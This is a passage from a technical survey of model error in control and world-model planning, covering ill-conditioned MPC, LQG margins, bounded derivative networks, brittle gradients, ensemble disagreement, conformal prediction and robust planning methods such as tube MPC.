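They describe two remedies that work online. One is singular value thresholding, which discards the weakest directions of the model. On the distillation column, the controller would no longer try to change the top share alone. If asked to change the top share by 1 and the bottom share by 0, it would aim for 0.39 and 0.49, the closest it can get in the easy direction. Errors of 20% in the inputs would then alter each output by less than 0.1, but both products would miss their targets.

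Input move suppression adds a penalty on changes in the inputs. In a least-squares calculation with singular values σ₁ and σ₂, a penalty p changes the condition number of the matrix to be inverted from σ₁²/σ₂² to

(σ₁² + p)/(σ₂² + p).

For the column, a penalty of p = 0.039 lowers the condition number from about 20,000 to 100. Qin and Badgwell knew of no academic work on choosing a penalty that gives a desired condition number in every situation the controller may encounter. *Move suppression calculations for well conditioned MPC* has since shown how to calculate the penalty exactly for a single controller matrix.

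Engineers can also adjust the gains before installing the controller. O'Connor and colleagues scale the gains so that the largest effect on each output is 1, then round every gain to the nearest value in the series 1, 0.917, 0.840 and so on. Any two inputs then affect a pair of outputs either in exact proportion, so that the optimizer treats them as a single control, or differently enough to keep λ within 12. The rounding changes no gain by more than 4.3%. But if reflux and boilup typically move by similar amounts, this rule would round all four gains of the distillation column to the same size, and the optimizer would treat the column's two inputs as one.

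The value of that trade depends on whether the weak direction is real. A small effect may be necessary for control, and O'Connor and colleagues cite a plant where deleting a seemingly insignificant gain made the controller unstable. But if the effect is smaller than the model's uncertainty, the controller can't rely on it.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

A controller can also be fragile when the model has just one input and one output. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and the controller multiplies this estimate by gains that minimize an average quadratic cost. If the linear model and the noise statistics are right, no controller does better. When the controller can measure every state directly, the optimal gains also tolerate large model errors, keeping the system stable as long as the input has at least half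 its modeled effect. Engineers wondered whether a similar guarantee held when a filter had to estimate the state.

The whole abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two states,

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,

where u is the input and w a random disturbance of intensity σ. The controller measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1, and minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller gains are both f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gains are both d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

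Now let the input have m times the effect that the model assumes. For the loop to be stable, two coefficients of its characteristic polynomial must be positive, which requires

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An input just over 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ shrink the range towards zero, and even the smallest values allow the input to be no more than 6.25% stronger than expected.

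The controller is exactly optimal for its model, so the search did not fail, but optimality on the model does not guarantee tolerance for errors in it. Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, which gives up some of its accuracy but can make the loop much more tolerant if the disturbance enters only through the input. With q = 1 and an assumed intensity of a million, the loop stays stable when the input has anywhere from about half to six times its modeled effect. In the original example, where the disturbance enters both states equally, no choice of q and σ helps much.

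### When a network reverses the sign of a gain

If a model has the wrong sign for a gain, the controller's corrections push the output further from its target, whereas an error only in the gain's size can make them too strong or too weak. Suppose a unit of input raises an output by 0.5, but the model predicts that it lowers the output by 0.2. To bring the output from 1 to 0, the controller applies an input of 5, and the output rises to 3.5. At the next step it applies 17.5 and the output reaches 12.25, so planning more often only makes the output grow faster.

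Process engineers worried about errors in a model's gain, the derivative of its output with respect to its input, when vendors began to put neural networks into controllers. Turner and Guiver warn in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003) that a gain with the wrong sign makes the controller close valves that it should open. A network can fit outputs well and still have poor derivatives. Turner and Guiver give an example of a network trained on industrial data until its test error stopped falling, whose derivative mainly reflected where the data lay. Qin and Badgwell confirm that in the common networks of that time, the derivative also fell to zero far from the data. A controller that divides by the gain then computes a very large input.

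Even if each gain is limited to a plausible range, the computed moves can become huge when two inputs have nearly proportional effects on the outputs, as in the distillation column.

Turner and Guiver's alternative is the bounded derivative network. An ordinary network of the kind they discuss adds up terms of the form tanh(x), which always lie between −1 and 1. They use such a network as the derivative of the model, and its integral as the model itself. In the simplest case,

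y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x, so dy/dx = tanh x + 1.1.

This gain lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for every input, so it never reaches zero or changes sign. Far from the data, the curve becomes a straight line. In a larger network, the weights determine similar limits for each input, and training can keep those limits within a range the engineer chooses.

The guarantee covers only the model. If the engineer chooses the wrong sign, the network will reproduce the mistake everywhere. It also can't represent a process whose gain changes sign, such as a burner in which adding fuel raises the temperature until the air runs short and then lowers it.

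Turner and Guiver worked for AspenTech, which sold a controller based on this network, and their claim that neural networks should never control a plant directly served the company's marketing. They report more than 30 applications in polymer production, but no trial against an ordinary network on the same plant. They made the same case in a journal article, *Introducing the bounded derivative network* (2005). The idea spread to Siemens, where Minin and Lang (2009, *Monotonic Recurrent Bounded Derivative Neural Network*) developed a version because a control loop can lose stability if the model contradicts the known direction of an effect. Qu and colleagues apply a softer constraint of this kind by penalizing a collision risk that rises with braking.

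### Brittle gradients in learned world models

The networks in current world models have far more inputs than a polymer plant, and gradient planners use the networks' derivatives directly. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these derivatives are much less reliable than others.

Their planner, GRASP, doesn't roll out the model one step at a time. It treats the intermediate states as unknowns, like the actions, and adjusts both together to reduce

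Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²,

where F is the world model. When this sum is zero, each state follows from the one before it, and the states form a possible trajectory according to the model. The planner can evaluate all the steps in parallel and avoids computing derivatives through a long rollout.

For states far from the goal, however, the planner found tiny changes to the state that made the model predict that an action of zero would lead straight to the goal. The real system has no such state. Similarly, an invisible change to a picture can alter the label an image classifier predicts.

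This is the reverse of the problem with the distillation column, where the plan needs large inputs because the real system hardly responds in one direction. Here, the model predicts a very large response to a change that would barely affect the real system, so the plan seems to need almost no input. An engineer who looks only for extreme actions would miss this error.

Psenka and colleagues prove that no smooth objective can avoid the problem entirely, because it must depend on the derivatives with respect to the states if its minima are to be trajectories that the model allows. GRASP therefore ignores these derivatives in most updates and rewards every predicted step for approaching the goal. Every 100 updates, it improves the actions with a few ordinary gradient steps through the full rollout. On Push-T with a horizon of 40, it succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% when the state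 derivatives remained in use and 1.6% without the full rollouts.

These figures count success inside the learned model, so they don't show that the plans would work in the real environment. A planner could also score higher by exploiting the model more effectively. The shortcut itself is still evidence of brittle derivatives, regardless of the scores.

A planner that chooses only actions can't edit a state directly. But the starting state comes from a camera image, so someone who alters the image can alter the state. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such attacks on trained agents. The attacks changed each pixel by no more than a fixed amount and left the environment and the model untouched.

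The study measures an attack's damage by the normalized drop in reward. Its search found attacks on DreamerV3 that caused an average drop of 1.034 over 26 Atari games and 0.682 over 20 simulated control tasks. Random search over the same kinds of attack reached only 0.446 and 0.352, so a test with weak attacks can make an agent look much more robust than it is. The study's search also found damaging attacks on three other agents, including TD-MPC2, which plans with its model.

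We can't tell from the results which part of an agent failed, because a change to the image passes through the encoder, the dynamics and the policy. Ordinary camera noise is also less harmful than an attack, because nobody has chosen it to do damage. But a planner chooses its actions, so sensitivity to actions deserves as much suspicion as sensitivity to an attacker's changes to the image.

### Checks to run at the planned points

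The engineer can use the model alone to examine its derivatives along the plan the robot is about to carry out. The model's average sensitivity over its training data is a poor guide to its sensitivity along that plan.

A useful starting point is how far the outcome would move if every action were slightly off. Let y be a predicted quantity with a physical meaning, such as the final position of a block, and let aᵢ be the planned actions. If each action may be wrong by a fraction r, then to a first approximation y can change by up to

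r · Σ |aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ|.

For the top product of the distillation column, with r = 0.2, the check gives 0.2 × (35.07 + 34.07) = 13.8, which matches the error found by hand. With top product flow and boilup as inputs, it gives 0.2. The check distinguishes the fragile plan from the safe one without any knowledge of the real column. If an action can have an error even when it is set to zero, the engineer should replace r·aᵢ with an absolute error.

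The predicted cost is the wrong quantity for this check because its slope is zero at a minimum. A plan that minimizes the cost therefore appears insensitive, even if the cost rises steeply around it. The engineer can also test larger errors by rolling out perhaps 100 copies of the plan with random changes to the actions. This adds about a ninth to the computation of a CEM planner that draws 300 candidates in each of three rounds.

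An engineer can detect brittle gradients by comparing the derivative with the effect of a realistic change. If the derivative predicts that moving the gripper 1 centimeter further will shift the block by 5 centimeters, but the block shifts by only 1 centimeter in the model's own rollout, the gradient reflects a local irregularity in the network. A similar test adds noise to the starting latent state, about as much as the encoder's output varies between two nearly identical frames. If the model then no longer predicts success, the plan depends on a detail that the camera can't measure reliably.

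Where physics fixes the direction of an effect, the engineer can specify the expected sign in advance and check that the model's gain matches it at every planned step. Gains close to zero also need checking, especially if the plan compensates for them with large actions. When there are several outputs, the singular values of the gain matrix show which combinations are hard to control, provided the engineer first divides each variable by the size of its typical changes.

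A model can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. The two-parameter model fitted to an old controller's data, x(t+1) = 0.64x(t) + 0.2u(t), has a smooth derivative with the right sign. According to the model, its plan to bring the state from 1 to 0 would miss by only 0.13 if the input were 20% off. Yet the input's real effect is five times as large as the model predicts. A small, deliberate change to the real system's input would reveal the error, because adding 0.1 would raise the next state by 0.1 instead of the predicted 0.02.

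## Estimating how wrong the model can be

Changing one input and measuring the result shows the model's error at one point. To design a controller that tolerates errors, an engineer needs a bound on the error that holds wherever the system may go. Control engineers get such bounds by assuming, for example, that the system is nearly linear or that disturbances never exceed a known limit. These assumptions are hard to justify for a neural network that predicts latent states, so developers of world models mostly estimate the error from data.

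### Bounds from control engineering

A linear system responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, so an engineer can bound the model's error separately at each frequency ω. Let M(ω) be the model's response and P(ω) the real system's, both written as complex numbers. An additive bound A limits the difference between them, while a multiplicative bound W limits the difference as a share of the model's response:

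|P(ω) − M(ω)| ≤ A(ω) and |P(ω) − M(ω)| / |M(ω)| ≤ W(ω).

The formula 100/(s + 1), which leaves out two short lags in the real system, has the following errors.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Model's gain | Additive error | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.7 | 3.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.95 | 4.7 | 47% |
| 41 | 2.44 | 2.7 | 112% |

The relative error shows where the controller must not rely on the model. Let T(ω) be the ratio of output to target that the model predicts with feedback. If W(ω)·|T(ω)| stays below 1 at all frequencies, the feedback loop is stable for every stable system within the error bound W(ω). With a controller gain of 1, the product at 41 radians per second is 1.12 × 0.92 = 1.03, so the design fails the test. If the engineer halves the gain, the product never exceeds 0.88.

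To find W, engineers feed the system sine waves or random noise at several operating points, average out the measurement noise, and draw a curve above the largest error they see. The curve needs a margin for frequencies and conditions they did not test.

When the equations are known but parameters such as a cart's weight are not, it is simpler to give each parameter a range. Set-membership identification derives this range from measurements. The engineer assumes a limit on the disturbance and keeps every parameter value that fits all the data. Suppose y = bu + w, where the disturbance w is between -0.1 and 0.1. If an input of 1 gives an output of 1.05, b is between 0.95 and 1.15. If an input of 2 gives 1.9, b is between 0.9 and 1.0, so only values from 0.95 to 1.0 fit both measurements. If the engineer had assumed a limit of 0.04, no value of b would fit both, which would show that the limit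 or the equation is wrong.

This method also shows when data are uninformative. Because the old controller always applied u = −0.7x, the recordings constrained only a − 0.7b in the model x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t). The set therefore still contains infinitely many pairs (a, b), including the true values (1.2, 1) and the misleading fit (0.64, 0.2).

Mario Milanese and Carlo Novara extended set membership to nonlinear systems by assuming a limit L on how fast the model's error changes as the state and action change. If the model was off by 0.02 on a recorded transition, its error at a distance d from that transition is at most 0.02 + L·d, ignoring noise. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.3, that is 0.17. Data can rule out an L that is too small but can't prove that any L is large enough.

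In the late 1990s, the control theorist Lennart Ljung proposed model error modeling, which treats the residuals, the measured outputs minus the predicted ones, as data for a second model. The engineer fits a flexible model from the input u to the residual e on fresh data,

e(t) = g₁u(t−1) + g₂u(t−2) + … + noise,

and computes a confidence band for its response at each frequency. If the band includes zero everywhere, the data give no evidence against the original model. The outer edge of the band can serve as an additive bound. Where the input contained little of some frequency, the band is wide, so a recording of slow movements would not make the formula without lags look accurate at 41 radians per second. The method needs noise that is unrelated to the input, which feedback can violate, and a second model flexible enough to capture the error.

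### Disagreement between models

A common way to estimate a learned model's error is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. Kurtland Chua and colleagues popularized this for planning in 2018 with PETS. They trained about five networks, each on a different resample of the data, to predict a normal distribution over the next state. CEM then scored each action sequence by its average return over rollouts through different networks. Averaging reduces an error made by only one of five networks to a fifth of its size, but does not reduce an error they all share.

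Developers now also use the disagreement itself, as a penalty on the predicted reward or as a warning in a safety filter. For M networks with predictions f_m and average prediction μ, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives it as

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖².

Suppose five networks predict that a block will stop at 9.9, 9.95, 10, 10.05 and 10.1 centimeters. Then u is 0.005, and its square root, the spread, is 0.07 centimeters. If the floor is wet and the block slides to 12 centimeters, the mean prediction is off by 2 centimeters, about 28 times the spread.

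When each network predicts a bell curve, some of the predicted variation is randomness in the system, which more data would not remove. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate it out by computing

D = H(average of the M curves) − average of H(each curve),

where H = −log ∫p² measures how spread out a distribution p is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, D is zero. If five networks predict equally wide curves that don't overlap, D is log 5, or about 1.6, and it stays there however far apart the curves move. D can therefore flag an unfamiliar transition, but it can't tell a planner how many centimeters of clearance to leave.

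### Gaussian processes and learned covariances

The distribution over functions that PILCO fits to its data is a Gaussian process. Its kernel k(x, x′) describes how strongly the values at two inputs are related. After n observations, the variance at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹kₓ,

where K holds the kernel values between the recorded inputs, kₓ those between x and the recorded inputs, and ν is the noise variance.

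With a single observation, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and ν = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.10 at the observation, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. If the engineer assumes a function that varies three times more slowly, the same data give a standard deviation of 0.34 at a distance of 1. Once the kernel is fixed, the standard deviation depends only on the inputs, not on the measured outcomes, so it stays the same if the floor becomes slippery. The standard computation also grows with the cube of the number of observations, which rules it out for millions of video frames.

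A neural network can instead predict the size and shape of the error directly. Given prediction errors e, training adjusts a covariance matrix Σ(s, a) to minimize the average of

½(eᵀΣ⁻¹e + log det Σ).

For a single predicted number, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant, ½(e²/σ² + log σ²), where e is the prediction error and σ is the predicted standard deviation. It is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, because the first term grows if σ is too small and the second grows if σ is too large. The fitted σ describes typical errors near the training data, and nothing forces it to grow elsewhere.

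A small change in the training objective can ruin this estimate. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published code of a world model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The code draws a sample from the predicted bell curve, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalizes the sample's squared distance from the true outcome y. The average penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², so training pushes σ towards zero however noisy the system is. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The method does not use σ to train the robot's policy, but its developers had taken the low value as a sign that the environment had almost no randomness.

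### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a bound on the model's error that holds with a stated probability. It needs a calibration set of transitions that the model did not train on.

1. Compute the size of the model's error on each one.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable chance δ that a new error exceeds the bound.
4. Use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound q. If that position is beyond n, the bound is infinite.

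The guarantee holds if the new error and the calibration errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The method makes no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose a robot plans 20 steps ahead and accepts a 10% chance that any of the 20 errors exceeds its bound. Dividing this equally allows each step a 0.5% chance, and the total is at most 10% even if the errors are related. The bound is finite only if 0.995(n + 1) does not exceed n, where n is the number of calibration transitions, so at least 199 are needed. With 199, the bound is the largest error among them. With 1,999, it is the 1,990th smallest, so the nine largest errors could be even larger without changing it. Lowering the accepted chance from 10% to 1% would raise the minimum to 1,999 transitions.

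Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine this with a covariance matrix to bound the model's error for SLS², a planner that stays far enough from obstacles to allow for any error within the bound. They score an error e as eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where Σ is the covariance matrix, so the bound is an ellipsoid that is wider in directions where the model is usually less accurate. Their calibration transitions came from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the model trained on those same transitions, its errors on them would probably be smaller than in operation, and the bound would be too tight.

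### Why planning breaks the guarantee

A planner chooses which states and actions the model predicts, so the model's errors in operation may differ from those measured during calibration. If an error bound holds for 90% of randomly drawn plans, it fails for about 30 of 300 such candidates, and the planner favors those among the 30 whose errors make them look better than they are.

The guarantee also holds only on average across transitions, not for each kind of situation. Suppose 0.4% of the calibration transitions involve the gripper touching the edge of an object, and the model is badly wrong on all of them. A bound that fails on 0.5% of transitions can fail on every one of these. If the model wrongly predicts that such contacts produce good grasps, the planner may include one in every plan, which would raise the chance of failure from the stated 10% to nearly 100%.

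Adding calibration data from the same source would not help, because the number 199 concerns only the sample size. Nath and colleagues state the exchangeability assumption and support it by varying the starts and goals in their recordings and by keeping planned states within an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states. The planner can still combine familiar states with unfamiliar actions.

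### Tests of ensemble disagreement

Recent experiments suggest that ensemble disagreement ranks errors better than it measures their size. Singh tested the ANYmal model's five-member ensemble on 20 trajectories, using recorded actions. Over the first 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90. If disagreement were a correctly sized standard deviation, about 68% of errors would fall within it. Only 16% did at one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. To cover 68%, disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger over 100.

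The ensemble members' predictions could differ only slightly because 89% of their parameters were identical. The software also fed the average prediction back to all of them at every step, which kept their rollouts from diverging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. No planner selected the actions in this test, and coverage would probably have been even lower if one had.

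Disagreement can even fail to rank predictions by their error when the actions are unusual. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error of 0.678 on data from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, on data from random actions. A planner's candidate actions may resemble either kind of data, depending on how freely the planner searches.

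Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors for DINO-WM on the block-pushing task Push-T, then made the simulated floor slippery partway through each run. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement between the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the block, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level.

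To find out why, they replaced the earlier frames in the model's input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of how the block was moving. Prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. The predictors had apparently learned not to use the block's motion, because in training the block moved only while the robot pushed it. None of them could detect the sliding, so it could not make their predictions disagree. The three predictors had much less training than the published DINO-WM, but that model didn't use the motion either.

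*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports the same failure with a simulated car. When the car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed. Adding models to the ensemble would probably not fix this. The 100-model ensemble in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* represents uncertainty due to limited data better than five models do, but if none of the data show a slippery floor, all 100 can make the same mistake.

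Long rollouts can hide errors in another way. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of recurrent model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The model had drifted back to familiar latent states that no longer matched the real situation. It also overestimated rewards, which Berger and colleagues link to the same drift. Since the policy had trained inside this model, ordinary exploitation could explain part of the overestimate. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in DINO-WM. Disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, but its rank correlation with error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth.

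### Proposed corrections

The simplest correction is to multiply the spread by a factor measured on held-out data, with a separate factor for each horizon. On the released ANYmal model, Singh found that this restored coverage within one standard deviation. Within two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was only 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. On episodes new to Singh's own models, the rescaled spread was close to the target in only 72 of 180 checks.

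Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration transitions that resemble the planned one. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) gives a calibration transition at distance d from the planned one a weight of ρ^d, with ρ between 0 and 1, and the planned transition a weight of 1. To limit the chance that the model's error exceeds the bound to 0.5% per step, the calibration weights must add up to at least 199, or the bound is infinite. If ρ = 0.5 and every calibration transition is 3 units away, each has a weight of 0.125, so the planner needs 1,592 of them. When the planned transition is too far from the data, the bound therefore becomes infinite rather than misleadingly small.

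The guarantee still weakens when the error distribution shifts. If δ is the chosen chance of failure and wᵢ are the weights after scaling all of them, including the new point's, to add up to 1, the probability that the bound holds is at least

1 − δ − Σ wᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when the new error is swapped with calibration error i. It is zero under exchangeability, but nobody can compute it without knowing the real errors. If the sum is 0.05 at each step, the bound on the probability of failure over 20 steps is 20 × 0.055 = 110%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem for whole trajectories also assumes that the visited states are independent of the calibration data, which is strictly speaking violated when a planner uses the calibrated bounds to choose its route.

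Engineers can also calibrate on complete runs of the planner, so that the data reflect the plans it chooses. If each run contributes one score, such as its largest error, the 10% no longer has to be split over 20 steps, and nine runs are enough for a finite bound. Engineers also don't have to assume that neighboring transitions in a run are exchangeable. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) similarly bounds the gap between whole planned and real trajectories, for planning problems drawn from a fixed distribution. But a planner that uses the new bound chooses different plans, so the engineer has to check the bound again on fresh runs.

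Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the bound during operation. After each step, Cao and Bansal compare the predicted latent state with the encoding of the new camera image and update the chance of failure used to compute the next bound:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + λ(δ* − miss(t)).

Here δ* is the target miss rate, and miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With their settings, δ* = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers δ by 0.04, which widens the bound, while a success raises δ by 0.01.

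Without a cap on the bound, the share of misses over N steps differs from the target by at most 17/N with these settings, even if the errors are not exchangeable. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is at most 21.7%. After 100 steps, about 7 seconds on Cao and Bansal's robot arm, it could be as high as 37%, and over 20 steps every bound could fail without violating the guarantee. However, Cao and Bansal cap the bound at a limit calibrated on recorded trajectories, and this brings back the exchangeability assumption. They acknowledge that recovery maneuvers missing from those recordings can violate it. The bound also widens only after the robot has measured a large error, which is too late if the first bad prediction causes a crash.

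## Planning against a set of possible models

A model and a bound on its error define a set of possible systems, those that differ from the model by no more than the bound. If the real system is in this set, requiring a plan to work for every system in the set rules out plans that succeed only because the model is wrong.

### The small-gain condition

In a feedback loop, one model error can cause the next. The state moves away from the prediction, the controller reacts, and its reaction changes how wrong the model is at the next step. Let Δ be the model error, treated as a system with its own gain, and let M be the rest of the loop, through which the effect of the error returns to its input. The small-gain theorem guarantees a stable loop if M and Δ are each stable and

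‖M‖ · ‖Δ‖ < 1.

If a disturbance returns at 0.8 of its size after each trip around the loop, its total effect is at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 times the original. If it returns at 1.03 times its size, the sum grows without limit. The test W(ω)·|T(ω)| < 1, which rejected a controller gain of 1 for the system with two lags, requires the disturbance to shrink on each trip at every frequency.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, apply the theorem to linear models with estimated parameters. Suppose a model with a single state has errors Δ_A in the effect of the state and Δ_B in the effect of the input, and the controller is u = Kx. If the model predicts that the state is multiplied by c at each step, the condition becomes

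|Δ_A + Δ_B·K| / (1 − |c|) < 1.

The model fitted to an old controller's data, x(t+1) = 0.64x(t) + 0.2u(t), had errors of −0.56 in the coefficient of x(t) and −0.8 in the coefficient of u(t). The controller designed from this model, K = −3.2, gives c = 0, and the left side is |−0.56 + 2.56| = 2. The test therefore rejects it, and it would in fact double the size of the real state at every step. For the old controller, K = −0.7, the two errors cancel and the left side is zero.

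An engineer normally knows only limits on the errors. If the errors can be as large as 0.56 and 0.8, with either sign, the left side for the old controller could reach (0.56 + 0.56)/(1 − 0.5) = 2.24. The test now rejects a controller that keeps the real system stable, because the set also contains systems in which the errors add up instead of canceling.

### H-infinity design and the structured singular value

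For linear systems, the gain in the small-gain condition is usually the H-infinity norm, the largest amplification at any frequency and in any direction:

‖M‖∞ = max over ω of σ̄(M(ω)),

where σ̄ is the largest singular value. In H-infinity design, the engineer searches for the controller that makes this number as small as possible. If it is 4, the loop stays stable for every stable error with a gain below 0.25. An LQG controller instead minimizes an average over all frequencies. It can leave a narrow peak that hardly affects the average but makes the loop fragile at that frequency.

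The small-gain test is exact if the error can be any linear system of bounded gain, but the engineer often knows more about the error. In the distillation column, for example, an error in the reflux doesn't change the boilup. Suppose there are two separate errors, δ₁ and δ₂. The output of the first reaches only the input of the second, with a gain of 0.05, and the output of the second reaches only the input of the first, with a gain of 5. The largest gain is 5, so the small-gain test allows only errors below 0.2. But a disturbance must pass through both errors to return to where it started, which multiplies it by 0.25·δ₁·δ₂. The loop is stable as long as both errors stay below 2, ten times the limit from the test.

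John Doyle introduced the structured singular value, μ, for such cases in 1982. It is defined by

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest error of the known structure that makes the loop unstable).

In the example, μ is 0.5. The worst-case ratings of the distillation column's controllers were also values of μ. Computing μ exactly becomes intractable as the number of separate errors grows, so engineers use upper and lower bounds.

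These methods work best when one linear model with a bounded error describes the system throughout a task. A robot hand that makes and breaks contact has no such model. Planners that use world models therefore apply the same idea along one planned trajectory at a time.

### Planning for the worst model in the set

The most direct way to plan against a set U of models is to give each plan the highest cost that any of them predicts, and choose the plan for which this cost is lowest:

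min over plans u of max over models T in U of D(u, T).

Suppose a delivery robot may be on a dry, damp or wet floor, and its planner has a model of each. A fast plan has penalties of 1, 1 and 10 under these models, and a slow plan has penalties of 4, 4 and 5. The fast plan has the lower average penalty, 4 against 4.33. A min-max planner chooses the slow plan because its worst penalty is 5 rather than 10.

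Min-max planning also removes the disappointment that the optimizer's curse causes. Let D̄(u) be the worst cost of plan u over the set, D(u) its real cost, û the plan with the lowest D̄ and u* the truly best plan. If the real system is in the set, then

D(û) ≤ D̄(û) ≤ D̄(u*).

By the left inequality, the chosen plan never costs more than predicted. Subtracting D(u*) bounds the loss by D̄(u*) − D(u*), the amount by which the worst-case prediction overestimates the cost of the best plan. The single-model bound depended instead on the largest error among all the candidates. However, a min-max planner may reject an excellent plan because one model predicts a high cost for it. It also remains vulnerable to errors that all the models share. If every model predicts a successful grasp where the real gripper misses, the worst case is still a successful grasp, and the planner makes the same mistake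 as a single-model planner.

Choosing all actions in advance makes min-max planning stricter than it has to be, because a real system can measure the state and react. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner chooses each action after seeing the current state. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the theory in papers published in 2005. For every state s and action a, the designer specifies a set P(s, a) of possible probability distributions over next states. The value of a state then satisfies

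V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

Suppose a fast route earns 10 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, while a safe route always earns 8.5. The model estimates that the fast route has a 90% chance of success, which gives it an expected value of 9. If the true chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, the fast route's robust value is 8, and the planner takes the safe route. If more data narrow the range to between 87% and 93%, the robust value rises to 8.7 and the planner switches to the fast route.

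The extra minimization often takes little computation. If P(s, a) contains every distribution that differs from the model's by at most a share δ of the probability, the worst distribution moves that share from the best next states to the worst available state. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that for several statistically motivated sets, the whole calculation takes only slightly longer than ordinary planning.

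This efficiency depends on the set being rectangular, which means that the choice of distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for another. But real model errors often have a common cause. For example, a floor may be slippery everywhere or nowhere, but a rectangular set also includes a floor that is slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever it needs to slide, and a planner that prepares for such a floor is more cautious than necessary.

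### Tubes around a planned path

Tube MPC reduces the work further, because the planner needs only one path. The planner calculates how far the real system can stray from that path and keeps the path at least that far from every limit. David Mayne, María Seron and Saša Raković published a standard version for linear systems in 2005.

Take a system with x⁺ = x + u + w, where x is the position, u is the input and w is an unknown error of at most 0.1 in either direction. The position must not exceed 1. The planner ignores the error and computes a path z from planned inputs v, so that z⁺ = z + v. During the run, a feedback rule corrects half of any deviation:

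u = v − 0.5(x − z).

The deviation e = x − z then follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If the system starts on the planned path, e is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. It never exceeds

0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2.

The tube around the plan therefore has a half-width of 0.2, and the real position stays within its limit as long as the planned position is at most 0.8. The planner must also reserve 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the available input for corrections.

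Without feedback, the deviation follows e⁺ = e + w, and the half-width grows by 0.1 at every step, reaching 1 after ten steps. For a system that starts at 0, this is the whole distance to the limit, so the plan for the tenth step could not be above 0.

The margin prevents the plan from settling at 0.95, even if the errors are usually tiny and average zero. It also doesn't help if the error bound is too low. With a constant error of 0.15, the deviation approaches 0.3, and a plan that stays at 0.8 would bring the system toward 1.1.

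### SLS²: tubes for a latent world model

Nath and colleagues built their planner, SLS², on system level synthesis, a method that optimizes how the whole feedback loop responds to errors. SLS² can therefore choose the feedback rule together with the plan, whereas the example above fixed the rule in advance.

1. The latent state ζ combines the encoder's output for the current image, 12 numbers in the task with a cube, with the changes in these numbers since the previous frame. A small network serves as the predictor.
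2. A classifier learns to recognize latent states that break the task's safety limit, from simulated images with known labels. The limit takes the form g(ζ) + η ≤ 0, where η is a safety margin calibrated on unsafe images held back from training.
3. Conformal prediction supplies an ellipsoid E for the model's error at each planned step.
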